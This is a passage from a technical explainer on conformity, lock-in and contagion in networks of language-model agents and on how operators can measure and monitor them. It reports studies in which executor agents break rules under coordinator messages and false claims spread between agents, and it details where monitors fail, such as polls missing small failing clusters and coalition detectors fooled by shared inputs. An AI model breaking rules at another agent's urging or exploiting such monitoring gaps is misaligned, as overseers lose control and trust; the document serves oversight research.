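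The percentages also depend on details of the test, such as the prompt's wording. Five versions of the prompt's opening all produced the same type of curve, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Even when lock-in is possible for a pair, it occurs only if something gives the disfavoured option a majority. A default setting could do this, as could an update that turns the agents' leaning against an option they have already agreed on.

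### Agents that never change their answer

The researchers tested whether a temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect by adding agents that always gave the same opinion and later removing them. When 35 of these agents joined the 50 ordinary ones, the Gemma group moved to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

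The formula can predict how many fixed agents it takes. Suppose there are z fixed agents for every ordinary one, all with opinion s (+1 for A, −1 for B). The majority that agents see is then

$$v = \frac{m + zs}{1+z}$$

and the group comes to rest where m = tanh[β(v + h)]. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 50 that has settled on A loses its A majority when about 15 fixed agents on B join, and it remains on B when they leave. About six fixed agents on A would then be enough to bring it back, because the agents lean that way.

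This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the researchers traced it by gradually changing the fixed agents from 30 on B to none, then to 30 on A, and then reversing the sequence. Over part of the range, the majority opinion among the ordinary agents was different in each direction, even with the same number of fixed agents. The agents had no memory, so the past could affect them only through the group's current opinions.

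Delay may explain some of the difference between the two journeys. The researchers measured the result 50 steps after each change. A step is one agent's revision, so each agent may have revised only about once by then. The test in which fixed agents joined and then left does not have this weakness. The predicted tipping points also agreed well with the measured ones across models.

In another experiment, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), fixed agents made consensus much rarer but did not bring the group around to their opinion. Making 10% of agents fixed moved the group's final average opinion by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% with Llama and from 91% to 10% with Mistral. The two findings are compatible because 10% would also be too few in the example with β = 2, where fixed agents must make up about 22% of all agents to overturn the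 majority.

### A grid on which bias decided the outcome

De Nobili obtained very different results on square grids whose opposite edges are connected, where each agent saw only its four neighbours. All the agents on a grid ran on the same small model (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini or Mistral 7B). The prompt told the agent to reply only "yes" or "no", listed its neighbours' states and asked which state it would like to have. In half the runs, De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" throughout.

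The strength of bias relative to coupling varied by model. In the notation of the original formula for P(A), Llama had a bias of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35 per neighbour at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). With these values, an agent picks its preferred word 99.6% of the time when its neighbours are evenly split and 94% of the time when all four hold the other word. Four neighbours that agree have a combined pull of 1.4, half the bias. De Nobili's description of the bias as nearly ten times the coupling compares it with the pull of a single neighbour.

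Phi-4 Mini's coupling was close to zero at every temperature. Mistral's was between 0.1 and 0.2, and its grids became almost unanimous even at the highest temperature. The agents therefore agreed mostly because they shared a bias, and De Nobili concludes that such a consensus provides little more evidence than one agent's answer.

As the temperature rose, the agents' choices became more random and the fluctuations in m reached a peak, resembling a phase transition. At the transition in the Ising model, the peak grows in proportion to the grid's side length raised to the power 1.75. De Nobili measured powers of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4 Mini and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi-4 Mini's power matches the Ising value, yet its agents hardly influenced one another, so there can't have been a transition. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence, because this model's bias disappears over a narrow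 range of temperatures. Operators therefore can't infer from a peak in fluctuations alone that agents are following one another.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | All agents visible | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | nine, including two commercial ones | three, with at most 8 billion parameters |
| Options | 100 pairs of opinions | "yes" and "no" |
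| Question to the agent | which opinion it wants to support | which state it would like to have |
| Other agents it sees | 49 | 4 |
| Result | majority often overrides bias | bias overrides majority |

The options probably explain part of this, since De Marzo and colleagues had already found a strong preference for "yes". De Nobili swapped the two words for a whole run at a time, which lets the two preferences cancel in averages over many runs, but within each run every agent still favours the same option.

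The model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, had weak coupling in both. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, larger models usually followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. De Nobili's three models might therefore have shown little lock-in even in groups where every agent sees all the others.

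The threshold also depends on the network. Llama's combined coupling of 1.4 is above the threshold of 1 for a group in which everyone sees everyone, but below the grid's threshold of about 1.76 (four times 0.441). So even without any bias, agents that respond this way could hold a lasting majority in the fully connected group but not on the grid.

The question put to the agents may matter most. De Nobili reports that, in preliminary tests, changing the prompt could dramatically alter the balance between coupling and bias. A later experiment with Mistral 7B, described next, also asked for "yes" or "no", but about something more meaningful. Its agents responded strongly to what others had done. Neither original study used the same prompt on both networks, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

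### How many others an agent sees

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B. They prompted agents to act as social-media users who want to maximise engagement. An agent saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that had shared the post, then answered whether it would share it too. An agent that declined got another chance only when more of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and no agent could take back a share.

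An agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them who had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30% of their contacts had shared it. For agents with 152 contacts, the threshold was only about 10%.

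The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents shared each of three posts about migration and the police at most 23% of the time. In a network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post reached about 73% of agents when 1.6% had shared it at the start. The reach of the other posts increased only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

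To predict these cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured how a single agent responded for 147 numbers of contacts. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number who had shared. A standard theory of cascades, given these results, predicted the outcomes of the full simulations well, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. A single curve based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared wrongly predicted that three of the posts would take off more easily than they did, and it missed the sudden spread of the gun post in the sparse network.

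Evaluators must therefore measure the response curve across the numbers of neighbours that agents will have in deployment. A curve measured with 49 visible peers may not hold for agents that see four or four hundred.

### Shared and separate feeds

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) examined when a calculation for one average agent can replace a simulation of the whole group. He fitted simple formulas to the decisions of language models in a simulated economy, then varied what the agents saw. When they all saw the same signal, the error of the average-agent calculation shrank in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents, N, grew. When each community of agents saw its own distorted version of the signal, the error shrank only as the number of communities grew, not as agents were added to existing communities.

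This pattern held in 12 of 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models. The signals were artificial and the agents were fitted formulas, so the test does not show how large the error would be in a real deployment. It does suggest that when departments or customers have separate feeds, operators should analyse each one before adding up the results.

### Agents that meet in pairs

An agent can also help form a majority without seeing one. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the agents remembered only their last five meetings and knew nothing about the rest of the group.

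An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues obtained the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then ran simulations from this table without calling the model again. The results closely matched those of simulations with live models. The table serves the same purpose as the response curve in the other experiments.

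The word an agent preferred when its memory was empty was a poor predictor of the group's choice. Groups of 24 agents sometimes strengthened the initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that the individual agents lacked. When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

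Group size also affected the result. Small groups could settle on either word, because a few early matches could decide the outcome. Larger groups settled on the same word more and more often, until they did so every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents for one pair of words on Llama to about 10,000 for another pair on Qwen. On Llama, agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

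A small pilot can therefore mislead operators. It may produce a mixture of outcomes where the full deployment would always produce the same one, or its agents may favour the option that a larger group would reject.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks, where each could interact only with its neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won on every network. The other two involved GPT-4o. In groups of 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could interact, while "he" won every run when each agent had only four fixed neighbours.

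Networks with four neighbours per agent took up to twelve times as long to reach consensus. But sparse networks restored agreement for one pair of words on which large Llama groups never agreed when everyone could meet. This effect required neighbours' memories to become correlated, which happened because the same neighbours met repeatedly.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* similarly found that a measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where groups ended up. In these experiments, the shape of the network thus seems to affect how quickly agents agree more than what they agree on. Network shape mattered much more in Baumann and Starnini's cascades, where a post had to spread from a few agents and sharing was irreversible.

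The network also determines how much influence a few fixed agents have. Passaro and colleagues used a network in which some agents had many more links than others, and measured how many agents that never changed their word it took to overturn an established word. The median was 3% of the group when the fixed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. For most models, networks were easier to overturn than groups in which everyone could meet. An operator who tests only such groups may overestimate how stable a good convention is.

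### Is there a largest group that can agree?

De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models the coupling β falls as the list of other agents gets longer. They concluded that each model has a critical group size beyond which coordination is practically unattainable. Itkin argues that this limit comes from how models read long lists, not from the group's dynamics. The dispute is partly about what counts as agreement.

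De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. An agent that sees everyone else on A still picks B with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of N has roughly $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. This number is below 1 only if

$$\beta > \tfrac12 \ln N$$

Itkin asks only whether a lasting majority is possible, which requires β > 1 at any group size. A group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 meets this condition, and about 98% of its agents hold the same opinion, but the group is practically never unanimous.

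| Model | Largest group that can be unanimous (De Marzo and colleagues) | Largest group with a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (3 70B and 3.3 70B respectively) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |

Itkin treats β = 1 as De Marzo and colleagues' criterion too, but their published sizes come from the stricter condition. The choice of criterion can determine whether there is any limit on group size. Itkin found that DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 regardless of list length, and so reports no critical size. Under the stricter condition, groups of DeepSeek agents could be unanimous only up to a size of about 45.

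The dispute is also about why β falls. Itkin found that agents always followed a clear majority of 75%, however long the list was, but became less likely to follow a slight majority as the list grew. When he added a sentence with the exact count to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling. β also did not fall for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which reason before answering, even without the count.

However, GPT-4o could also say which opinion was more common in a long list when that was the only question, and De Marzo and colleagues saw no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks. The problem may therefore be that the model doesn't count carefully when asked for its own opinion. Either way, a designer could make a large group follow its majority more closely by showing agents a running tally, without changing the model.

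The decline may also be specific to certain models and prompts. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents for the three models tested, and the bias tended to fall. Larger groups of those agents would therefore be more prone to lock-in. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents on GPT-4o mini held free-text discussions, and most had instructions to oppose a policy privately but try to fit in. Between 55% and 65% conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no trend by group size.

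### What two options and no memory leave untested

Most of these experiments concern preferences, for which no answer is correct, and agents may behave differently when they can work out the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models with seven peers, some or all of which gave a wrong answer. When all seven did, models with at least 27 billion parameters followed them 7% of the time, compared with 28% for models with at most 4 billion. Small and medium models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when about half the peers or more had stopped supporting it. Larger models may thus follow majorities more than smaller ones do on opinions, but less on facts.

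Memory can slow an agent's response to its neighbours or prolong it. Itkin gave DeepSeek a controlled history of interactions and measured how each one affected its next change of attitude. Earlier interactions together had about 47% as much weight as the current one, and their effect disappeared after a few steps. A response curve measured on an agent with no history leaves out this effect. Including it takes many more measurements. The naming game has 1,365 possible memories with two words, and would have 66,430 with three.

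Groups with many options can also get stuck part of the way to agreement. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 150 agents a list of words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. When an agent heard a word from another agent, it had to accept or reject it. If it accepted, both agents dropped all their other words. If it rejected the word, it added the word to its own list unless it was already there.

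Two numbers describe an agent in this game: how often it accepts a word it already has (π) and how often it accepts a new one (φ). When two words remain, the group should move towards agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted new words, and raising the temperature, which makes output more random, slowed its agreement. Phi-3 rarely accepted them, but it also rejected many words it already had. At the lowest temperature, its groups were still using about seven words after 90,000 meetings, whereas higher temperatures helped them agree. A test with two fixed options would not reveal these differences.

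More options also make a convention's stability harder to judge. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show in *Indirect tipping* that a convention stable against one rival may not be stable against another.

Many opinions are also a matter of degree, such as how risky a loan is. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) models these with three influences: the neighbours' opinions, the agent's own initial opinion and a bias from training. In the two-option experiments without memory, agents can't draw on their own initial opinions. An agent that holds on to its initial opinion could prevent lock-in or preserve a bad majority after the others have changed their minds.

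Reasoning can also change the collective result. In Itkin's simulated economy, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.73 when agents reasoned before deciding and −0.43 when they answered directly. The lock-in percentages for Gemini and ChatGPT come from models with little or no reasoning, so they may not hold for agents that reason first. Each group also contained only copies of a single model. Different models had mostly similar biases across the 100 opinion pairs, which suggests that a mixed group would often lean the same way, but the researchers did not test one.

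## How to measure which regime a network is in

Coupling and bias vary so much that operators can't rely on values from published experiments. They have to measure both in their own agents by questioning the agents one at a time, analysing logs, or changing one agent's output and watching the others.

### Questioning one agent

A response test needs only a copy of the agent and its usual prompt. The operator makes up the neighbours' choices, asks the agent many times for its own choice, and counts the answers. In this invented example, the agent has four neighbours and answers 200 times for each possible split between A and B. The neighbour sum is the number of neighbours choosing A minus the number choosing B.

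| Neighbours on A | Neighbour sum | Agent picks A (of 200) | Log-odds of A | Picks predicted by the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 30 | −1.72 | 29 |
| 1 | −2 | 60 | −0.84 | 63 |
| 2 | 0 | 112 | 0.24 | 110 |
| 3 | 2 | 152 | 1.15 | 154 |
| 4 | 4 | 181 | 2.23 | 180 |

The calculation follows the method that De Nobili used on grids.

1. Add ½ to the number of A answers and ½ to the number of B answers, divide the first by the second, and take the logarithm. The halves keep the result finite if the agent always gives the same answer.
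2. Fit a straight line to these log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds of A} = 2\,(\text{bias} + \text{coupling} \times \text{neighbour sum})$$

Here the line has a height of 0.21 where the neighbour sum is 0, and a slope of 0.49. Halving the height gives a bias of 0.105, and halving the slope gives a coupling of 0.247 per neighbour.

3. Find the largest change that one neighbour can make. On the fitted line, the probability of A rises most, from 31% to 55%, when a second neighbour joins the one already on A. Each neighbour's entry in the influence matrix is therefore 0.24, and the row adds up to 0.95.

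The standard errors are about 0.04 for the bias, 0.016 for the coupling and 0.06 for the row sum. A thousand answers are therefore too few to be sure that the row sum is below 1, as Dobrushin's condition requires. Four times as many answers would halve the standard errors. Taking the largest change directly from the counts would give 52 in 200, or 26 percentage points, and a row sum of 1.04. The fitted line helps because the largest of several noisy differences tends to be too high.

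This calculation gives every neighbour the same weight. If some neighbours matter more, the operator can fit a separate coefficient for each. De Nobili warns that agents may also react to the order in which the prompt lists neighbours, so the operator should shuffle them. The operator can fill in the whole matrix by repeating the test for each kind of agent and entering zeros for pairs of agents that aren't neighbours.

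De Nobili fitted the line to logs of the agents' ordinary updates, which avoids the need for a separate test. But the logs contain few cases where a strongly biased agent faces a majority for the option it disfavours, so De Nobili had to pool data from neighbouring temperatures for Mistral. In logs, an agent may also appear to follow its neighbours when they are all responding to the same input.

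The test should use the same wording and number of visible neighbours as the deployment. Temperature matters for some models, although raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed the curves of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. De Nobili found slightly different output probabilities when the same model ran on different graphics processors.

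Agents that exchange free text need a different test, such as the paired runs with and without an inserted error that Yu and colleagues used. With 100 pairs per agent, the range of their estimates was about a fifth as wide as with five pairs, and another 50 pairs narrowed it only slightly. The combined predictions ranked conditions well, so operators can use such measurements to find the more fragile workflow. But they predicted the size of the change poorly, so they can't show how fragile that workflow is. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, only slightly better than a direct regression, which was off by 0.25 to 0.26.

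### Correlation and distance in logs

The correlation length measures how far dependence between agents' choices extends across the running network. To estimate it, operators need joint records of the agents' choices, matched by time, and a map of the links between agents.

1. Score A as +1 and B as −1, and subtract each agent's own average over the record, so that a constant shared leaning doesn't count as correlation.
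2. Multiply two agents' scores at the same moment. Average the products over all moments and all pairs d links apart, then divide by the average square of a single agent's score. The result is the correlation c(d).
3. Plot ln c(d) against d. If dependence fades exponentially, the points lie on a line with slope −1/ξ, where ξ is the correlation length.

Suppose the correlations at one, two, three and four links are 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. Each link multiplies the correlation by about 0.6, so ξ = −1/ln 0.6, or about two links. At this rate, a radius-8 monitor would leave out only agents at least nine links away, whose correlation with the central agent is about 0.01 or less. Unlike Dobrushin's bound, this estimate is not a guarantee, because many distant agents together can matter more than any one of them.

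Operators should also compare ξ with the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two agents. If ξ is much smaller, distant parts of the network vary almost independently, and pooled counts estimate the average reliably. If ξ is as large as the diameter, the whole network tends to move together, and no useful monitoring radius is large enough. A network only two or three links across has too few distances to fit a line.

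A correlation that levels off above zero with distance suggests long-range order or a common cause. Short-range correlations are less conclusive, since a grid locked into one majority can show them too. Operators therefore need logs from several runs with different starting states.

For a single pair of agents, a correlation estimated from 400 independent moments has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the correlation at six links in the example. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error. Moments close together add little information, because few agents revise their choices between them. De Nobili's grid study did not report a correlation length, so it does not show how well the method works on language-model agents.

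### Fluctuations at several network sizes

To estimate the susceptibility χ, operators need only the share of agents on A at many separate moments. They multiply the variance of that share by 4N, where N is the number of agents. If the share among 400 agents has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, χ is 4 × 400 × 0.05² = 4. If the agents were independent and chose A half the time, χ would be 1. With 200 independent readings, the standard error of χ is about 10%.

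A measurement at one network size is weak evidence of the regime, because networks in different regimes can have the same χ at that size. The table shows how the standard deviation of the share would change with size in three networks that look identical at 100 agents.

| Agents | Influence fades with distance | Grid at its phase transition | Common cause, or a different majority in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
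| 100 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 9.2 points | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 8.4 points | 10 points |

At a phase transition, χ peaks as the coupling or temperature changes. But agents that ignore one another can also produce a peak, as Phi-4 Mini's did. At a low temperature, they may all pick the option they prefer, so the share doesn't fluctuate. As the temperature rises, their bias fades, their choices become random and the fluctuations increase. De Nobili also divides by the temperature, as physicists do, so χ falls again when the temperature is high.

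A peak that grows with the network does not prove a transition either. De Nobili pooled runs with the original labels and runs with "yes" and "no" swapped. On a grid of 400 Mistral agents, m was close to 1 with the original labels and about −0.5 with the swapped ones. De Nobili's formula uses the size of m without its sign, so the pooled values were about 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625 however large the grid is. Multiplying this variance by N makes χ grow in proportion to N. If the same two values held on the largest grid, with 1,225 agents, the pooling alone would give a χ of about 64 at a temperature of 1.2, which is most of the reported peak of about 80. The ordinary random fluctuations to which De Nobili attributes the growth would leave χ the same at every size.

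Operators should calculate fluctuations within each run separately from differences between runs. To show a transition, they also need a response test that shows enough coupling and a correlation length that grows near the peak. Repeating the measurement at several network sizes takes many model calls. De Nobili's study used about a billion, although its largest grid had only 35 agents on each side.

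### The reproduction number

Xie and colleagues describe how to estimate R by following one false claim through the message logs. The logs show which messages entered each agent's context, and the analyst judges from each agent's output whether it relies on the claim. The analyst then divides the number of new adoptions by the number of spreaders, meaning all agents that adopted the claim, even those that passed it to nobody.

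If the number of new adopters follows a Poisson distribution, its variance is R, so the standard error after observing n spreaders is

$$\sqrt{R/n}$$

Near R = 1, the standard error is 0.025 for 1,600 spreaders. If the true R is 0.95 or 1.05, it is two standard errors from 1, so an operator who checks only whether the estimate is above 1 will be wrong about 2% of the time. Distinguishing 0.98 from 1.02 equally well would take 10,000 spreaders. More spreaders are needed when a few agents with many recipients do most of the spreading, because this raises the variance. With a variance of 4 instead of 1, distinguishing 0.95 from 1.05 takes 6,400 spreaders. The estimate applies only to the claim that the operators traced, since a more plausible claim may spread faster.

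An agent may also change its answer for reasons other than the false claim, so the count needs a baseline. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents running Llama 3.3 70B that disagreed with a misinformed agent switched to its answer 32% of the time on one set of questions. They switched to an ordinary peer's answer 39% of the time. On a set of ethical questions, the figures were 23% and 50%. Much of the apparent contagion may therefore be a general readiness to change answers.

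When operators see only some of the agents, they miss the adopters outside their view and underestimate R. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, show how to correct this using only the number of visible agents in error at each step.

1. Fit a line that predicts the count one step later from the current count, and note its slope $r_1$. Do the same for two steps later, three steps later, and so on.
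2. If every agent is visible, $r_k = R^k$. If only some are, chance affects how many of the agents in error happen to be visible. This noise lowers all the slopes by the same factor b, so $r_k = bR^k$.
3. Divide each slope by the one before it. The factor b cancels and leaves R.

If the slopes are 0.18, 0.162 and 0.146, the usual estimate is the first slope, 0.18, but the correct value is 0.9. In simulations in the 2016 version of the paper, the method recovered the right value from as few as one of 10,000 units. The method assumes that R is below 1 and that new errors arrive from outside at a steady rate. According to *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020), the method gives wrong answers when this rate varies, as it would if a data feed were faulty only during working hours. Wilting and Priesemann applied the method to disease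 reports and brain recordings, not to AI agents.

### Slow recovery as an early warning

Networks often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In a fully connected group without bias, a small imbalance shrinks by a factor of 2.7 about every 1/(1 − β) rounds, as long as the coupling β is below 1. That is two rounds at β = 0.5 and twenty at β = 0.95. Operators can measure the recovery time by switching a few agents for one round and timing the return to normal.

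They can also look for slow recovery in the logs. If the network recovers slowly, the share of agents on A changes little from one reading to the next, so the correlation between successive readings is high. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes marked rises in this correlation and in the variance as the usual warning signs. With 400 readings and a true correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.02, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is only just detectable.

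*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied this measure to simulated communities of language-model agents with different values. The correlation was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. If disturbances fade at a constant rate, half of a disturbance disappears in about 46 steps in the first condition and about 16 in the second. The paper interprets the slower recovery as closeness to a tipping point, but slower recovery alone does not show that a collapse is near.

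In other fields, the method has a mixed record. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave no useful warning before honey bee colonies collapsed. The paper also cites studies in which such signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice and were of limited use on data from real lakes. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) cites ecological models that collapse without warning.

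The method misses changes of state caused by something other than a gradual loss of stability. A group of 50 agents can leave a metastable majority by chance while its coupling and bias, and therefore its recovery speed, stay the same. A software update can also push a network past its tipping point in one step. Anything else that makes agents slower to change, such as longer memories, can cause false alarms. Researchers who study only records that end in collapse may also overrate the method, because they never see how often the same signals appeared without a collapse.

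A related approach is to watch for unusual changes in the network's overall behaviour. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, repeatedly asked five GPT-4o mini agents the same questions and summarised the changes in their answers as a single number. A normal range fixed at the start caused repeated false alarms as the agents learned new facts. A range that moved with recent data avoided these false alarms but largely missed a gradual change in one agent. The analysis also fitted all time points together, so each value depended partly on later data that a live monitor would not have.

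### Influence or a common cause?

An operator can use a randomised test to tell whether agents agree because they influence one another or because they share a cause. Logs of ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish the two. At chosen moments, the operator randomly either delivers agent j's real output or replaces it with a different one, then compares how the other agents behave in the two cases. The choice is random, so it is unrelated to the agents' models, prompts or feeds, and any average difference in behaviour must come from j's output. If the other agents still tend to match j's original output when they received the replacement, they also share a cause.

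The operator can use the same test to measure how far influence travels by comparing agents one, two and three links from j. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 800 trials with the real output and 800 with the replacement.

In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) tested teams of four agents: two specialists, a coordinator and an executor. The executor could check that an action was allowed before taking it, act without checking, or do nothing. Zhu generated the other agents' work once and kept it fixed, then gave the executor the coordinator's real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format.

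| Message delivered | Executor breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Real | 21.4% |
| Neutral | 5.0% |
| None | 1.0% |

About four points of the roughly 20-point difference came from receiving any message in that format. Without the neutral message, those points would have looked like an effect of the coordinator's advice. The effect of the advice depended strongly on whether the coordinator recommended checking first or acting directly.

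Influence helped in other tasks, where only the real message showed the executor where to look up a requirement. Delivering that message raised safe completion by 74 points. Zhu built the tasks to create these situations, so the percentages don't estimate how often real teams break rules. The study covered 48 pairs of tasks of the first kind, with five runs per model. Its margins of error account for the fact that repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

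The result depends on how the operator replaces the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) requires changing only the message and leaving every other path between agents the same. It also delivers a message from a different test case to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) replaces disagreeing peers' messages with neutral text of the same length. When the outcome is an average over the network, the operator must exclude the altered agent's own output, as *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) does. Otherwise the average would change even if no other agent responded.

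Operators can also compare the effects of the two mechanisms. Yu and colleagues put the same kind of error either into the input that agents shared or into one agent's input alone. Averaged over six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input. For those workflows, protecting the shared input would matter more than blocking messages between agents.

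### Which measurements need the whole network

Most of these measurements work with partial data, but they need different parts of it.

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Bias and coupling | a copy of one agent |
| Influence matrix | a copy of each kind of agent, and a map of all the links |
| Correlation length | matched records of pairs of agents at many distances |
| Susceptibility | the network-wide share over time, or a random sample and the total number of agents |
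| R from traced claims | a sample of spreaders, with all the recipients of each |
| R from counts | the number of errors over time in a sample of agents |
| Recovery time | the network-wide share over time, or a large random sample |
| Influence or common cause | control over one agent's output, and a view of the agents that might respond |

Susceptibility (χ) is the easiest to get wrong. Levina and Priesemann (2017) warn in *Subsampling scaling* that observing only part of a system can strongly bias estimates for the whole, and that watching for longer doesn't remove the bias. Suppose 10,000 agents have χ = 5. The average correlation between two agents is then only 0.0004, so a random sample of 100 agents has χ = 1.04, close to the value of 1 for independent agents. An operator who knows the total number of agents can scale this up to 5, but distinguishing 1.04 from 1 takes more than 5,000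 independent readings.

### Tools for detecting coupling and groups

Several recent tools test for dependence among agents without assuming that they follow the formula for two options. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents' joint behaviour predicts the group's next state better than their separate behaviour does. Riedl checks that a result isn't due to chance by shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between agents. A second check shuffles the agents' identities.

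Riedl tried this mainly on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that each guessed a number. The guesses had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents given different personas and told to think about what the others might do took on complementary roles, while those given plain instructions showed little alignment. The agents never exchanged messages, so the dependence came through the shared feedback, and the test can detect coordination without showing that agents communicate. Short records tend to exaggerate the measured dependence, although Riedl corrects for this. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind before anyone claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

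In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for groups of agents by measuring how much each agent's internal activity reveals about every other agent's, then splitting the agents where these connections are weakest. With twelve small agents trained by reinforcement learning, the first split kept each planted group together in four of five runs. When two agents changed groups, the method detected the new groups in all five runs, even though the agents' rewards had returned to their previous level.

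Berg and colleagues also trained twelve agents separately to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98% of the time but had no influence on one another. Sorting them by behaviour produced three false groups. The new method avoided this mistake when each agent received its own random input, but it also found false groups when the agents received the same inputs. In a real deployment with shared prompts or feeds, it could therefore mistake a common cause for a coalition. The method also requires access to the models' internals. The language-model test used four names in prompts to a single small Qwen model, not four separate agents.

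*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) proposes a simpler measure. It takes how far agents' outputs depart from an even spread over all categories and divides that by the same figure for isolated agents. In simulations, the ratio was about 1.4 for agents that received images. The whole excess over 1 came from a piece of code that altered outputs in image tasks, and the ratio fell to about 0.87 when Liu switched the code off. With the code on, even isolated agents had ratios of about 1.5, so a high ratio does not show that agents influence one another.

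A test with GPT-4o mini and real images gave 1.72, but the baseline used isolated agents with text, so the images may explain the difference. The software also averaged part of the agents' output probabilities instead of having them exchange messages. For Liu's version that compares pairs of agents, one table gives 1.53 and another gives 1.15 for the same simulated condition. Operators therefore can't rely on the measure until it has been tested on agents whose true coupling is known.

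## Monitoring the whole network and weakening its dependence

When local checks are not enough, operators can collect information about the whole network or change the network so that local checks suffice. The right choice depends on how the failure happens. Enforcing an exact spending cap requires network-wide information, but stopping a false claim that spreads within minutes may require changing the network, because network-wide information can arrive too late.

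### Random polls

To estimate the share of agents that hold option A, an operator can pick n agents at random and read each one's current choice from its log. If the true share is p, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 agents, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate is within about 5 points of the true value 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so 400 readings work as well for ten million agents as for ten thousand.

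This margin holds even when agents strongly influence one another, because it comes from the random selection. It no longer holds if the operator picks neighbours together. A sample of 400 agents made up of 80 groups of five that always agree gives only 80 separate readings, and the margin grows to 11 points.

Polls often miss rare failures. If one agent in a thousand is failing, a poll of 400 agents finds no failures 67% of the time. A poll that finds none shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.75%. In a network of 10,000 agents, the same poll misses a cluster of 20 failing agents entirely 44% of the time. When it reaches the cluster, it usually includes only one or two of the 20, so operators should check the neighbours of each failing agent they find.

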